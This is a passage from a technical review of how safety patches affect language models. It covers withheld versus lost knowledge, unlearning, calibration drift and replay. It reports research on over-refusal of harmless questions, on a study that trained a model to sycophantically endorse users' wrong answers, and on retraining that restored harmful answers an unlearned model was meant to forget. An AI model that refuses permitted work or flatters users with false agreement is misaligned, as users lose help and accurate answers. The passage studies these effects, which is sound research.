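Many of the experiments on safety training measure knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A common way to score such tests is to check which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. This method doesn't have the model write a response, so refusals cannot lower its score. A patched model could refuse all of users' chemistry questions and still pick the right letter on a chemistry exam.

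*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that multiple-choice scores on hazardous subjects mainly reflect knowledge and are hardly affected by refusal. A stable MMLU score after a safety update is therefore good evidence that the model has kept its knowledge but almost no evidence that it is still helpful, because over-refusal could have doubled without changing the score.

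Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows, for reasons unrelated to refusal. Picking chloramine from a list of four gases is easier than naming it without the list, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

Because multiple-choice tests don't detect refusal, they are useful alongside open questions. If a patch lowers accuracy on open questions but not on the multiple-choice version, the model is probably withholding answers. If accuracy falls on both, refusal is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Llama-3's MMLU score fell 16 points after safety training followed by training on knowledge refusals. If the test forced a choice, refusal is less likely to explain the whole drop. Even then, the model may still have the knowledge but fail to express it for another reason.

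### Forgetting without loss

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep almost all of its knowledge of a subject while failing nearly every question about it. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and afterwards about 20,000 new ones.

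Within 150 training steps on the new people, accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers retrained it on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the missing answers. Yet accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150, and to 96% for the one at the end of training on the new people. By this test, the final model had lost about 4% of the answers, while the ordinary test suggested a loss of 80% or more.

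Zheng and colleagues explain the result by splitting performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand. The early steps of new training disrupt task alignment but leave the knowledge mostly intact. In their safety example, the training weakened safety, whereas patching is meant to strengthen it. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of absolute obedience cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals restored the score to about 99%. A sudden collapse in performance can therefore happen with little loss of underlying knowledge, but it does not follow that knowledge suppressed by refusal training would return as easily.

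Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* by examining the internal activity of models trained on one ordinary language task after another. When a prompt contains worked examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, certain attention heads carry a signal that identifies the task. The sum of these heads' average outputs is the task's function vector. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

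If $\theta$ stands for the task that the model takes itself to be doing, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

Forgetting could damage the skill itself, $P(y\mid x,\theta)$, or the choice of skill, $P(\theta\mid x)$. To distinguish the two, Jiang and colleagues put the original function vector back into a retrained model. This raised its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, by 7.3 points on average. In another case, subtracting the vector of the most recently learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. Neither intervention changed the model's weights, so the model must still have had the skill that produced the extra correct answers.

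They conclude that new training mostly masks old skills rather than overwriting them. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the recovery was partial and, for the added vectors, they reported the best result from five choices of layer. Their results also show why failure on one prompt doesn't prove that a model has lost a skill. After training on a series of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, but from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples. A tester who added examples to help the model recall the task would have concluded that it had lost much more of its ability.

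### Why a refusal patch might hide more than it erases

A mechanism for this sort of forgetting appears in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* by Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026). They built a simplified memory in which the model looks up each fact $i$ with a key

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about people's home towns, for instance, share most of their wording and differ in the name. As the model trains on new facts, the internal state $h_a$ that it computes for an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of roughly

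$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their own internal states. The right-hand side does not depend on $a$, so all the old facts move together towards the new answers. The model stops giving the old answers, although the old facts stay distinct from one another. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and cause the lasting damage.

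Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. When they taught it facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly eroded. When they taught it which companies make certain real products, recall never recovered. The kind of product gives a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift kept helping with the new facts and training never reversed it. Even so, subtracting the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

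A refusal patch should be an extreme case, because nearly all its target answers are the same. The gradients would point in similar directions and produce a strong common shift towards "I'm sorry", and nothing in training would reverse it. The model would also have few fact-specific answers to learn, so there would be little of the slow erosion. Refusal patches should therefore make a model withhold much of its knowledge but lose little of it, at least while its weights stay close to the original ones. This extrapolates from experiments that taught new facts, and the team studied only one pretrained model.

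### Real losses from unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals finds nothing useful. A patch that does this through machine unlearning can also damage related, harmless knowledge.

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) examined a 7-billion-parameter model from which other researchers had removed hazardous biology knowledge. They used RMU, a method that scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted material and is designed to preserve them elsewhere. The model's MMLU score fell only slightly, from 58.5% to 57.4%. But on 105 harmless questions built around keywords from the removed text, the average answer quality fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 46% of the answers received the lowest possible score. The model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates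 to medicine and biochemistry.

Ko and colleagues report that up to 98.7% of test questions drew useless answers from an unlearned model. They found these questions by training a second model to search for ones the unlearned model would fail, then keeping those it did worst on. The figure therefore shows that failures exist well away from the unlearning target, but not how often a user would encounter one.

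Making a model forget something generally does less damage to knowledge that is less closely related to it. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target passages, 3.6 on others in the same subject area and 2.9 in unrelated areas. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found the largest losses among the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the deleted ones. Some loss of related knowledge may be unavoidable if the deleted data also helped the model learn it. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) therefore counts damage as collateral forgetting only if retraining without the deleted data would have avoided it.

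Refusal can hardly explain drops on a multiple-choice test, but the knowledge might still be recoverable. To check this, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied 100 successive deletion requests to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then briefly retrained it on the deleted material. The table shows the model's accuracy, initially 65.5%, on the material it was supposed to keep.

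| Method | Learning rate | After 100 deletions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁶ | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5×10⁻⁶ | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| NPO | 3×10⁻⁶ | 64.1 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 5×10⁻⁶ | 52.3 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 3×10⁻⁵ | 37.9 | 45.6 |

At the two lower learning rates, the model recovered almost completely. Since the retraining used the deleted material and not the material in the table, most of the retained knowledge must have survived at those rates. At the highest rate, the model did not recover most of what it had lost.

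Accuracy before retraining was a poor guide to which collapses were permanent. With gradient ascent, accuracy was 6.2% in one case and 0.0% in another, but only one of these collapses was reversible. The models' internal activations were a better guide. On the deleted material, they had moved more than ten times as far at the highest rate as at the lower ones. A developer could measure this before deciding whether a model is worth repairing.

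The highest rate, 3×10⁻⁵, is below the 5×10⁻⁵ that Huang and colleagues used for DirectRefusal, so an update that large could do harm even if it teaches only refusals. The comparison doesn't show that DirectRefusal destroyed knowledge, because gradient ascent lacks the natural stopping point of refusal training. So far, the evidence for permanent loss comes mainly from deletion and aggressive training settings, while the evidence on refusal points mostly to withholding.

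### Whether the difference matters to users

A model that withholds an answer still stored in its weights is as useless to someone coughing in a bathroom as a model that has lost the answer. A fair measure of helpfulness should therefore count both as failures, which is a good reason to test patched models with open questions as well as MMLU.

How a developer can repair the model depends on whether it has lost the knowledge or is withholding it. If the model still has the knowledge, a small update that teaches it to answer harmless questions may be enough. Users can sometimes avoid refusals by rewording their prompts. When Zahraei and colleagues asked the model how an average citizen of a country would respond, instead of asking it to imagine being one, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. If the model has lost the knowledge, the developer has to teach it again or go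 back to an older checkpoint and lose every patch made since.

Restoring lost abilities can also undo the patch. Ko and colleagues took a model that had unlearned harmful answers and retrained it on the harmless questions it now failed. Its scores on questions related to the unlearned material rose from 3.5 to more than 7 out of 10, about as good as before the unlearning. But the share of harmful responses on the material it was meant to forget also rose, from zero to 10% with one training method and to 90% with another. When they instead repeated the unlearning and added the failed questions to the material to be preserved, harmful responses stayed at zero, but new failures appeared elsewhere.

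## Calibration after alignment and after repeated updates

After a safety patch, a model may still correctly name the gas that bleach and ammonia give off, but its confidence may no longer be a good indicator of whether its answers are right. Detecting this requires comparing confidence with accuracy over many answers. Researchers also use "calibration" for several different properties, and an update can change one without changing the others.

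### Token probabilities, stated confidence and refusals

On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence in option $j$ is that letter's share of the probability given to all the letters:

$$\hat p_j(x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(j\mid x)}{\sum_{k\in\{A,B,C,D\}}\pi_\theta(k\mid x)}$$

Users never see this number, but software can act on it, for instance by sending every answer below 80% to a human reviewer.

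The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". These words are generated text and may not match the probabilities.

Finally, a model can show that it is unsure by declining to answer. Ideally it would decline exactly the questions it would get wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability knowledge-aware refusal. Suppose a model would get seven of ten questions right and refuses three. Its refusal rate is 30% whichever three it refuses, but all seven of its answers are correct if it refuses the three it would get wrong, and only four are correct if it refuses three it would get right.

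Pan and colleagues measure how well a model picks out the questions it would get wrong and refuses them. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's chance of refusing a question and its chance of answering it incorrectly. They estimate it by running a test with refusals allowed, then making the model answer the questions it refused. They also tried four system prompts that asked for more or less caution. For a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, the refusal rates under the least and most cautious prompts differed by 93% of their average, while the index differed by only 6%. The cautious prompt made the model refuse more questions but hardly improved its choice of which to refuse. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with a 42% difference in the index. A safety patch that makes a model generally more cautious might well have the same effect as the cautious prompt, although nobody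 seems to have run this test before and after a patch.

### A ten-question example

The usual measure for the first two kinds of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, often ten groups that each span 10 percentage points, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

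In the following example, an update leaves a model's answers to ten questions unchanged but makes it more confident in them.

| | Five hard questions | Five easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, before and after | 3 | 4 |
| Confidence before the update | 60% | 80% |
| Confidence after the update | 85% | 95% |

Accuracy is 70% both times. Before the update, confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. Afterwards it is $\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac12(0.15)=0.20$.

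Coverage applies to systems that return a set of plausible answers instead of one. A method called conformal prediction builds the set from a score that is low for likely answers:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=-\log \hat p_y(x),\qquad C(x)=\{y: s_\theta(x,y)\le \hat q\}$$

Coverage is the share of new questions whose set contains the right answer. To choose the threshold $\hat q$, a developer takes $n$ questions with known answers that were not in the training data, computes the score of each right answer, and sorts the scores. For a coverage target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the score at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$.

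Suppose the developer in the example has used other questions to set a threshold that admits every option with a probability of at least 10%. On the three questions the model gets wrong, the right option has a probability of 20%, 15% and 5% before the update, so the sets of admitted options contain the right answer to nine questions out of ten. The update raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers and lowers those probabilities to 7%, 6% and 2%. Coverage drops to seven out of ten, with no change in accuracy. If the developer lowers the threshold to 6%, coverage returns to nine out of ten.

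The repair is easy here because the easy questions still have higher confidence than the hard ones. If the update had reversed this order, with 95% on the hard questions and 85% on the easy ones, no rescaling could have restored it. Researchers measure the order separately, often with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

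### One round of alignment

The best-known early case is GPT-4. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model's average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it, but its calibration got worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits the report with the first observation of this side effect.

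An earlier experiment had already found something similar, along with a cheap remedy. According to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a model that had gone through RLHF to make it helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated, but adjusting one number, the temperature $T$, largely fixed the problem on several tests. The adjustment replaces each probability with

$$\hat p_j^{(T)}=\frac{\hat p_j^{\,1/T}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1/T}}$$

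The experiment used a temperature of 2.5 throughout. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%. Temperature never changes which option has the highest probability, so the model's choices stay the same. As with withheld knowledge, the model apparently still contained much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six newer models with their base models. The table shows results on MMLU with the same plain prompt for both versions.

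| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruction-tuned | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 68.8 | 0.066 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 78.6 | 0.057 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 69.8 | 0.043 | 0.240 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 0.040 | 0.113 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 57.0 | 0.062 | 0.384 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.4 | 0.103 | 0.223 |

Between the base models and the finished ones, accuracy rose by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. Putting the question in the chat format that these models normally use added another 2.7 points of ECE. Calibration got worse in all six models, with increases in ECE ranging from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma. As with the safety tax, the size of the effect seems to depend a lot on how the developer trained the model. The comparison also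 includes every other change made between the base and finished models, so it can't show how much of the increase came from safety training.

The models' stated confidence was even less well calibrated. The researchers showed each model the four options in turn and asked for its confidence in each as a percentage. Average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. Since only one option in four is right, a model that answered "90%" every time would score 0.65, so some of the tuned models apparently gave high confidence to almost any option. They were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own. Presenting the same answer as the user's lowered average stated confidence by 18 points and improved ECE by about as much. A developer can therefore improve the calibration of stated confidence by rewording the prompt, without changing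 the weights.

Some evidence suggests that the damage to calibration doesn't keep growing. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning harmed calibration significantly, but that three epochs (passes over the data) of RLHF afterwards added no significant further harm. Those epochs were small steps towards one goal, so they only roughly approximate three different patches. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the initial harm persists because few developers measure it. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, while a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average.

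### Why the training objective matters

Take a kind of question on which option A is right 70% of the time and option B the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, its expected loss under supervised fine-tuning is

$$-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p=0.7$. The model does best by being exactly as confident as it should be. Under reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which is highest at $p=1$. The KL penalty in RLHF stops the model short of certainty, but not necessarily by much. At the optimum it raises the log-odds of A by $0.4/\beta$, so with $\beta=0.1$ a model that starts at 70% ends at 99%.

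*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a more general theory along these lines. The theory predicts good calibration after ordinary pretraining or SFT on questions like those in the training data, but gives no reason to expect it after RLHF or DPO. It also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because the model can't predict its final answer from the question alone.

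In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared the methods by training Qwen3-4B three ways on the same data. For multiple-choice and other classification tasks, they took the answer's probability as the model's confidence. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over seven tests.

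| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The paper's abstract says that reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but ECE fell under both. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap even if the model stays just as overconfident. Reinforcement learning also left AUROC roughly unchanged, though Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so some of the harm may have happened before the experiment. The best evidence against DPO comes from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.8% but AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, meaning that the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to which answers were wrong. A training method can evidently preserve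 or even improve an ability without preserving calibration.

SFT had an advantage in this comparison because the model was trained on the same seven tasks it was tested on, including the question "Is this answer correct?". A refusal patch gives the model no practice at what the tests measure. Every prompt it targets has the same right response, so a model that fits the data perfectly refuses with a probability near 1. The argument that SFT produces good calibration then applies to harmful requests of that kind, but it does not apply to the model's confidence in an answer about medicine.

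SFT can improve or worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and checked twelve ways of computing confidence. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and method, 112 ranked the model's outputs by quality less well after fine-tuning (43 of them significantly, in the statistical sense), and 104 ranked them better (47 significantly). In one example, a model gave a confidence of 0.39 to its correct answer that lightning can strike the same place twice. After fine-tuning, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70.

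Confidence estimates based on token probabilities tended to become too high, while those based on agreement among repeated samples tended to become too low. Two developers using different measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same update. On some datasets, outputs more similar to the training data also received higher confidence, regardless of their quality. If refusal patches have this effect, it should be strongest on harmless questions that resemble those the patch is meant to refuse.

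### Repairing calibration after one update

Xiao and colleagues tried to restore calibration in four models trained with RLHF or DPO. They think such training causes "preference collapse", where a model learns to prefer one answer almost always even if, say, only 70% of people prefer it. They think this carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

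Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trained the models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions paired with their correct answers. ECE fell from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly. Temperature scaling alone reduced ECE to 6–11%. Fine-tuning also reduced ECE on a different set of science questions, from 9–13% to 2–7%.

Despite its name, the version of the method that gave these results has no calibration term in its loss, and the researchers found that adding one made little difference. That version is therefore ordinary SFT on questions and answers, which fits the argument about training objectives. A more aggressive version, which also trained the models to predict the text of the questions, raised three models' accuracy from about 62% to at least 83% but left ECE at 9–10%.

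The researchers chose these four models for their poor calibration and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it was decently calibrated, so the starting figures of 14–20% are not typical of aligned models. They checked that the repaired models still wrote good answers, but not whether they still refused harmful requests. Retraining has brought back harmful answers in other experiments, including one in which Ko and colleagues repaired an unlearned model, so a developer who uses this remedy after a safety patch should test the patch again.

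Even training a model to endorse wrong answers can leave its calibration almost unchanged. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users who are wrong. The reward was +1 for endorsing a planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording. After 750 training steps, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions had gone from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance ($p=0.38$).

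Despite the paper's title, this is a null result. It is also weak evidence, because it comes from one short training run on one model, and that model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts in an audit before training. The 95% interval for the final ECE runs from 0.082 to 0.135, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Sahoo then used 200 held-out questions to fit a correction to the option probabilities. On the other 800, the correction reduced ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the original.

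### Coverage over a sequence of tasks

All these experiments involve one update or one kind of training. The main study of calibration over a longer sequence is by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*. They used five models: Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 billion and 8 billion, and Mistral 7B. Each went through eight sequences of tasks:

- the six GLUE tasks, which test language understanding
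- six harder tasks from SuperGLUE
- general questions, then law
- general questions, then medicine
- general questions, then programming
- MMLU questions in five bands of increasing difficulty
- news articles on five topics in turn
- a mixture of the law, MMLU and news sequences

The researchers trained the models on one task after another using LoRA, with 10,000 examples per task and each update building on the last. For each task, they set a threshold for 90% coverage and kept using it as the model changed.

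Coverage fell much more than accuracy. The average losses were 20.6 points of coverage and 5.4 points of accuracy, excluding programming, which required a looser substitute for coverage. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B on the GLUE tasks, coverage dropped from 0.92 to 0.61 while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

Continual-learning methods that protected accuracy did little to preserve coverage. The researchers tested ten continual-learning methods on Llama-3 8B with the mixed sequence, and coverage losses ranged from 22.8 to 30.2 points. The table shows some of these results.

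| Method | Type | Accuracy loss | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 8.3 | 33.1 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Regularization | 4.1 | 28.5 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Regularization | 4.6 | 29.7 |
| Experience replay, 1% of old data | Replay | 3.2 | 25.3 |
| Experience replay, 5% of old data | Replay | 1.7 | 22.8 |
| O-LoRA | Parameter isolation | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| PackNet | Parameter isolation | 3.5 | 30.2 |

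Replaying 5% of the old data, for example, prevented about four-fifths of the accuracy loss but less than a third of the coverage loss.

### Refitting the threshold

Shihab and colleagues propose a repair called "calibration replay", which does not change the model. They set aside 200 labelled questions for each task and never train on them. After every update, they run the new model on these questions and compute a new threshold for each task. The method has little in common with ordinary replay, which trains the model on old examples again.

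Its guarantee comes from a counting argument. If a new question comes from the same source as the 200 stored ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks when added to the 200 right-answer scores. The threshold is the 181st smallest of the stored scores, so the new score falls at or below it with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%. The argument works for any model, however much its weights have changed.

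On the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, several ways of recalibrating gave very different results.

| Recalibration after each update | Coverage loss |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, 200 questions | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh questions | 1.1 |

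Pooling guarantees coverage only on average. A shared threshold could give 99% coverage on easy questions and 81% on hard ones and still reach 90% overall. A separate threshold for each task avoids this, but then the system has to identify which task each question belongs to. That's simple for a product that sorts insurance claims but much harder for a general chatbot, where a question about bleach might count as chemistry, medicine or housekeeping.

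### Old thresholds and near-chance accuracy

The large coverage losses are partly due to the experiment's design. A threshold fitted to one model isn't guaranteed to give the intended coverage for another, and the experiment kept the old thresholds for all ten continual-learning methods while the models changed. Replay could have kept a model's confidence sensible and still failed this test if the probabilities had shifted enough. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that they found "a stale-threshold problem rather than an irreparable loss of model capability". They also report that shifts in the scores explain 89% of the variation in coverage loss, compared with 18% for changes in accuracy. But coverage at a fixed threshold is the share of scores below it, so a strong link with shifts in the scores is almost inevitable.

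The recovery also doesn't show that the model's confidence is informative again. The guarantee would hold even for a model that guessed at random, because the refitted threshold would let nearly every option into the set. A set with every option always contains the right answer but doesn't narrow the choice. The researchers report how often their sets contain the right answer but not how large the sets are, so it's hard to tell how useful the repaired sets would be.

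Some of the models were close to guessing. The paper's most striking drop in coverage is on MNLI, a task with three labels. Pythia-1.4B's coverage there fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on the unrelated task SST-2. Its accuracy changed by only two points, but it had started at 0.30, slightly worse than chance. To reach 87% coverage at that accuracy, the original prediction sets must have contained nearly all the labels most of the time. Coverage of 0.34 is about what sets with a single label would give. So the model went from spreading its probability over three labels to concentrating it on one, without getting any better at the task. This is a kind of overconfidence, but it isn't forgetting, because the model had not yet trained on MNLI. The stable accuracy also means little, because it was near chance from the start. On two other tasks, each with two labels, the same model started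 with accuracies of 0.39 and 0.49.

The paper's figures also conflict. In the one run with detailed results, Pythia-1.4B on the GLUE tasks, coverage averaged over the six tasks starts at 0.90, falls to 0.67 after the first update, is about 0.66 after the third, and ends at 0.93 after the sixth. Yet the summary of results reports a 15-point loss for the same model at the end of the same sequence, averaged over three runs. The paper puts the usual spread between runs at 1 to 3 points, so the two results can hardly both be right. The accuracy figures are inconsistent too. The repair cannot affect accuracy because it doesn't change the weights. One table accordingly shows Llama-3 8B losing 8 points of accuracy on the mixed sequence, but another reports a loss of only 1.9 points with the repair.

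Given these problems, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline one. A threshold can become unreliable after a single unrelated update, and stable accuracy does not show that it still works. It is much less clear whether the damage grows with the number of updates.

### Confidence after a thousand edits

If an update changes how a model ranks its answers by confidence, rather than its overall level of confidence, no new threshold or temperature will fix the damage. Anand (2026) found this kind of damage in Qwen2.5-7B after 1,000 sequential factual edits (*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*).

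The experiment tested 174 facts that the edits had not touched. For each fact, Anand showed the model a passage that either agreed with its memorized answer or contradicted it. Some contradicting passages were genuine updates and others were false. Anand then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the memorized answer and the competing one. A large difference means the model is confident in one answer over the other, and a well-calibrated model should be right most often in those cases.

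One set of edits used gentle LoRA training and left the MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model's confidence became a much poorer guide to whether its answers were correct. Anand measures this by letting the model answer its most confident cases first, then more and more of the rest, and averaging the error rate. The edits raised this average by 0.107, while random weight changes of about the same size raised it by only 0.005. Among the most confident quarter of decisions, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. In a more realistic test, where the model answered questions using retrieved documents, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%.

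The unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that the edits left the model's abilities intact. Every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 1/400, which suggests a test of about 400 questions, with a sampling error of about 2.4 points. The model's perplexity also nearly tripled, so the edits clearly did some damage. Random changes that raised perplexity almost as much did less harm to the ordering of confidence (0.088), but they also cut MMLU to 37%. General damage therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect.

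The order of the updates made a large difference to the size of the effect, as with Llama-3's two kinds of refusal training. On Mistral-7B, the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised the average error by 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047.

### From these experiments to safety patches

No published study appears to have measured calibration after successive refusal updates, so any conclusion about how repeated safety patches affect it is an inference from studies of other kinds of training.

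The closest direct measurement was made after a single round of training. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained a model to begin each reply with a marker for refusing or responding, then checked whether the marker's probability matched how often the model refused. After an adjustment for extreme refusal rates, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, and a temperature of 2 lowered it to 0.08. These figures measure how well the model predicts its own refusals, not the calibration of its confidence in facts.

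*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) found that some attention heads carry information about both refusal and hallucination (making up facts), and that training a model to hallucinate less can weaken its refusals. For safety patching, the reverse effect matters, that of stronger refusals on factual reliability. The shared attention heads make such an effect plausible, but they don't show whether it would be good or bad.

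The safest inference is that any patch that shifts a model's probabilities can invalidate a confidence cut-off chosen for the earlier version, even if the patch does no other harm. A company that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer should recheck its cut-off after every patch, which takes a few hundred labelled questions and no training.

It is less certain that patches would make a model steadily more overconfident. The argument about objectives suggests that patches made with DPO or reinforcement learning carry more risk than those made with SFT. But further RLHF added no significant harm in the 2023 study, and even a reward for confident errors had no clear effect on Qwen3-8B. Anand's result is the most worrying because rescaling can't repair the damage, but it comes from fact edits. These can make a model worse at distinguishing reliable recalled facts from unreliable ones,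 which training it to refuse need not do.

A developer who wants to know whether repeated patches have harmed calibration will need a fairly large test. With 1,000 questions, Sahoo's estimates of ECE were uncertain by about 0.025 in either direction, so the effect of one patch could easily be too small to detect. Comparing each version with the original model helps, as it does for losses of ability. AUROC would then show whether recalibration could fix a decline.

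Adjusting thresholds and temperatures also corrects only the numbers that software reads, not what the model writes, so someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine would still get an overconfident answer. To fix that, the developer would have to use open questions to separately test the confidence the model expresses in its answers, and correct it through the prompt or further training.

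## Replay: training on old material alongside the patch

Replay mixes old material into the training data for a new update. Part of each training step then covers things the model could already do, so any damage to those abilities raises the loss and training corrects the damage.

### What goes into the buffer

The buffer is the stored set of examples that a developer mixes into each update. For the bleach patch, a batch of 16 training examples might look like this:

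| Material | Example | What it protects | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patch | A request for a drink made from bleach and ammonia, with a refusal | (Teaches the new behaviour) | 4 |
| Harmless lookalikes | A question about what to do after breathing the fumes, with a full answer | Willingness to answer questions near the target | 4 |
| Earlier patches | A request for help with an office burglary, with a refusal | Refusals that earlier patches taught | 2 |
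| General instructions | Arithmetic, code and letters, with complete answers | Everyday helpfulness and reasoning | 5 |
| Pretraining text | A passage from an encyclopedia | Broad knowledge and language | 1 |

The lookalikes are often newly written, but they replay the old behaviour of answering. For a reasoning model, the general examples should include the working as well as the answers. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run with such a mix, which combined part of the base model's original post-training data with outputs from the unmodified model, some of them written in reasoning mode to preserve the ability to reason.

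### The combined loss

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, write the loss as a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{CE}(f_\theta(X),Y)+\beta\,\text{CE}(f_\theta(X_r),Y_r)+\alpha\,\text{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r),Z_r)$$

CE is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, averaged over tokens. $X$ and $Y$ are the new prompts and answers, and $X_r$ and $Y_r$ come from the buffer. The last term's targets are $Z_r$, the logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) that the old model gave for the buffer text, rather than the stored answers. It penalizes the mean squared difference between $Z_r$ and the current model's logits for the same text.

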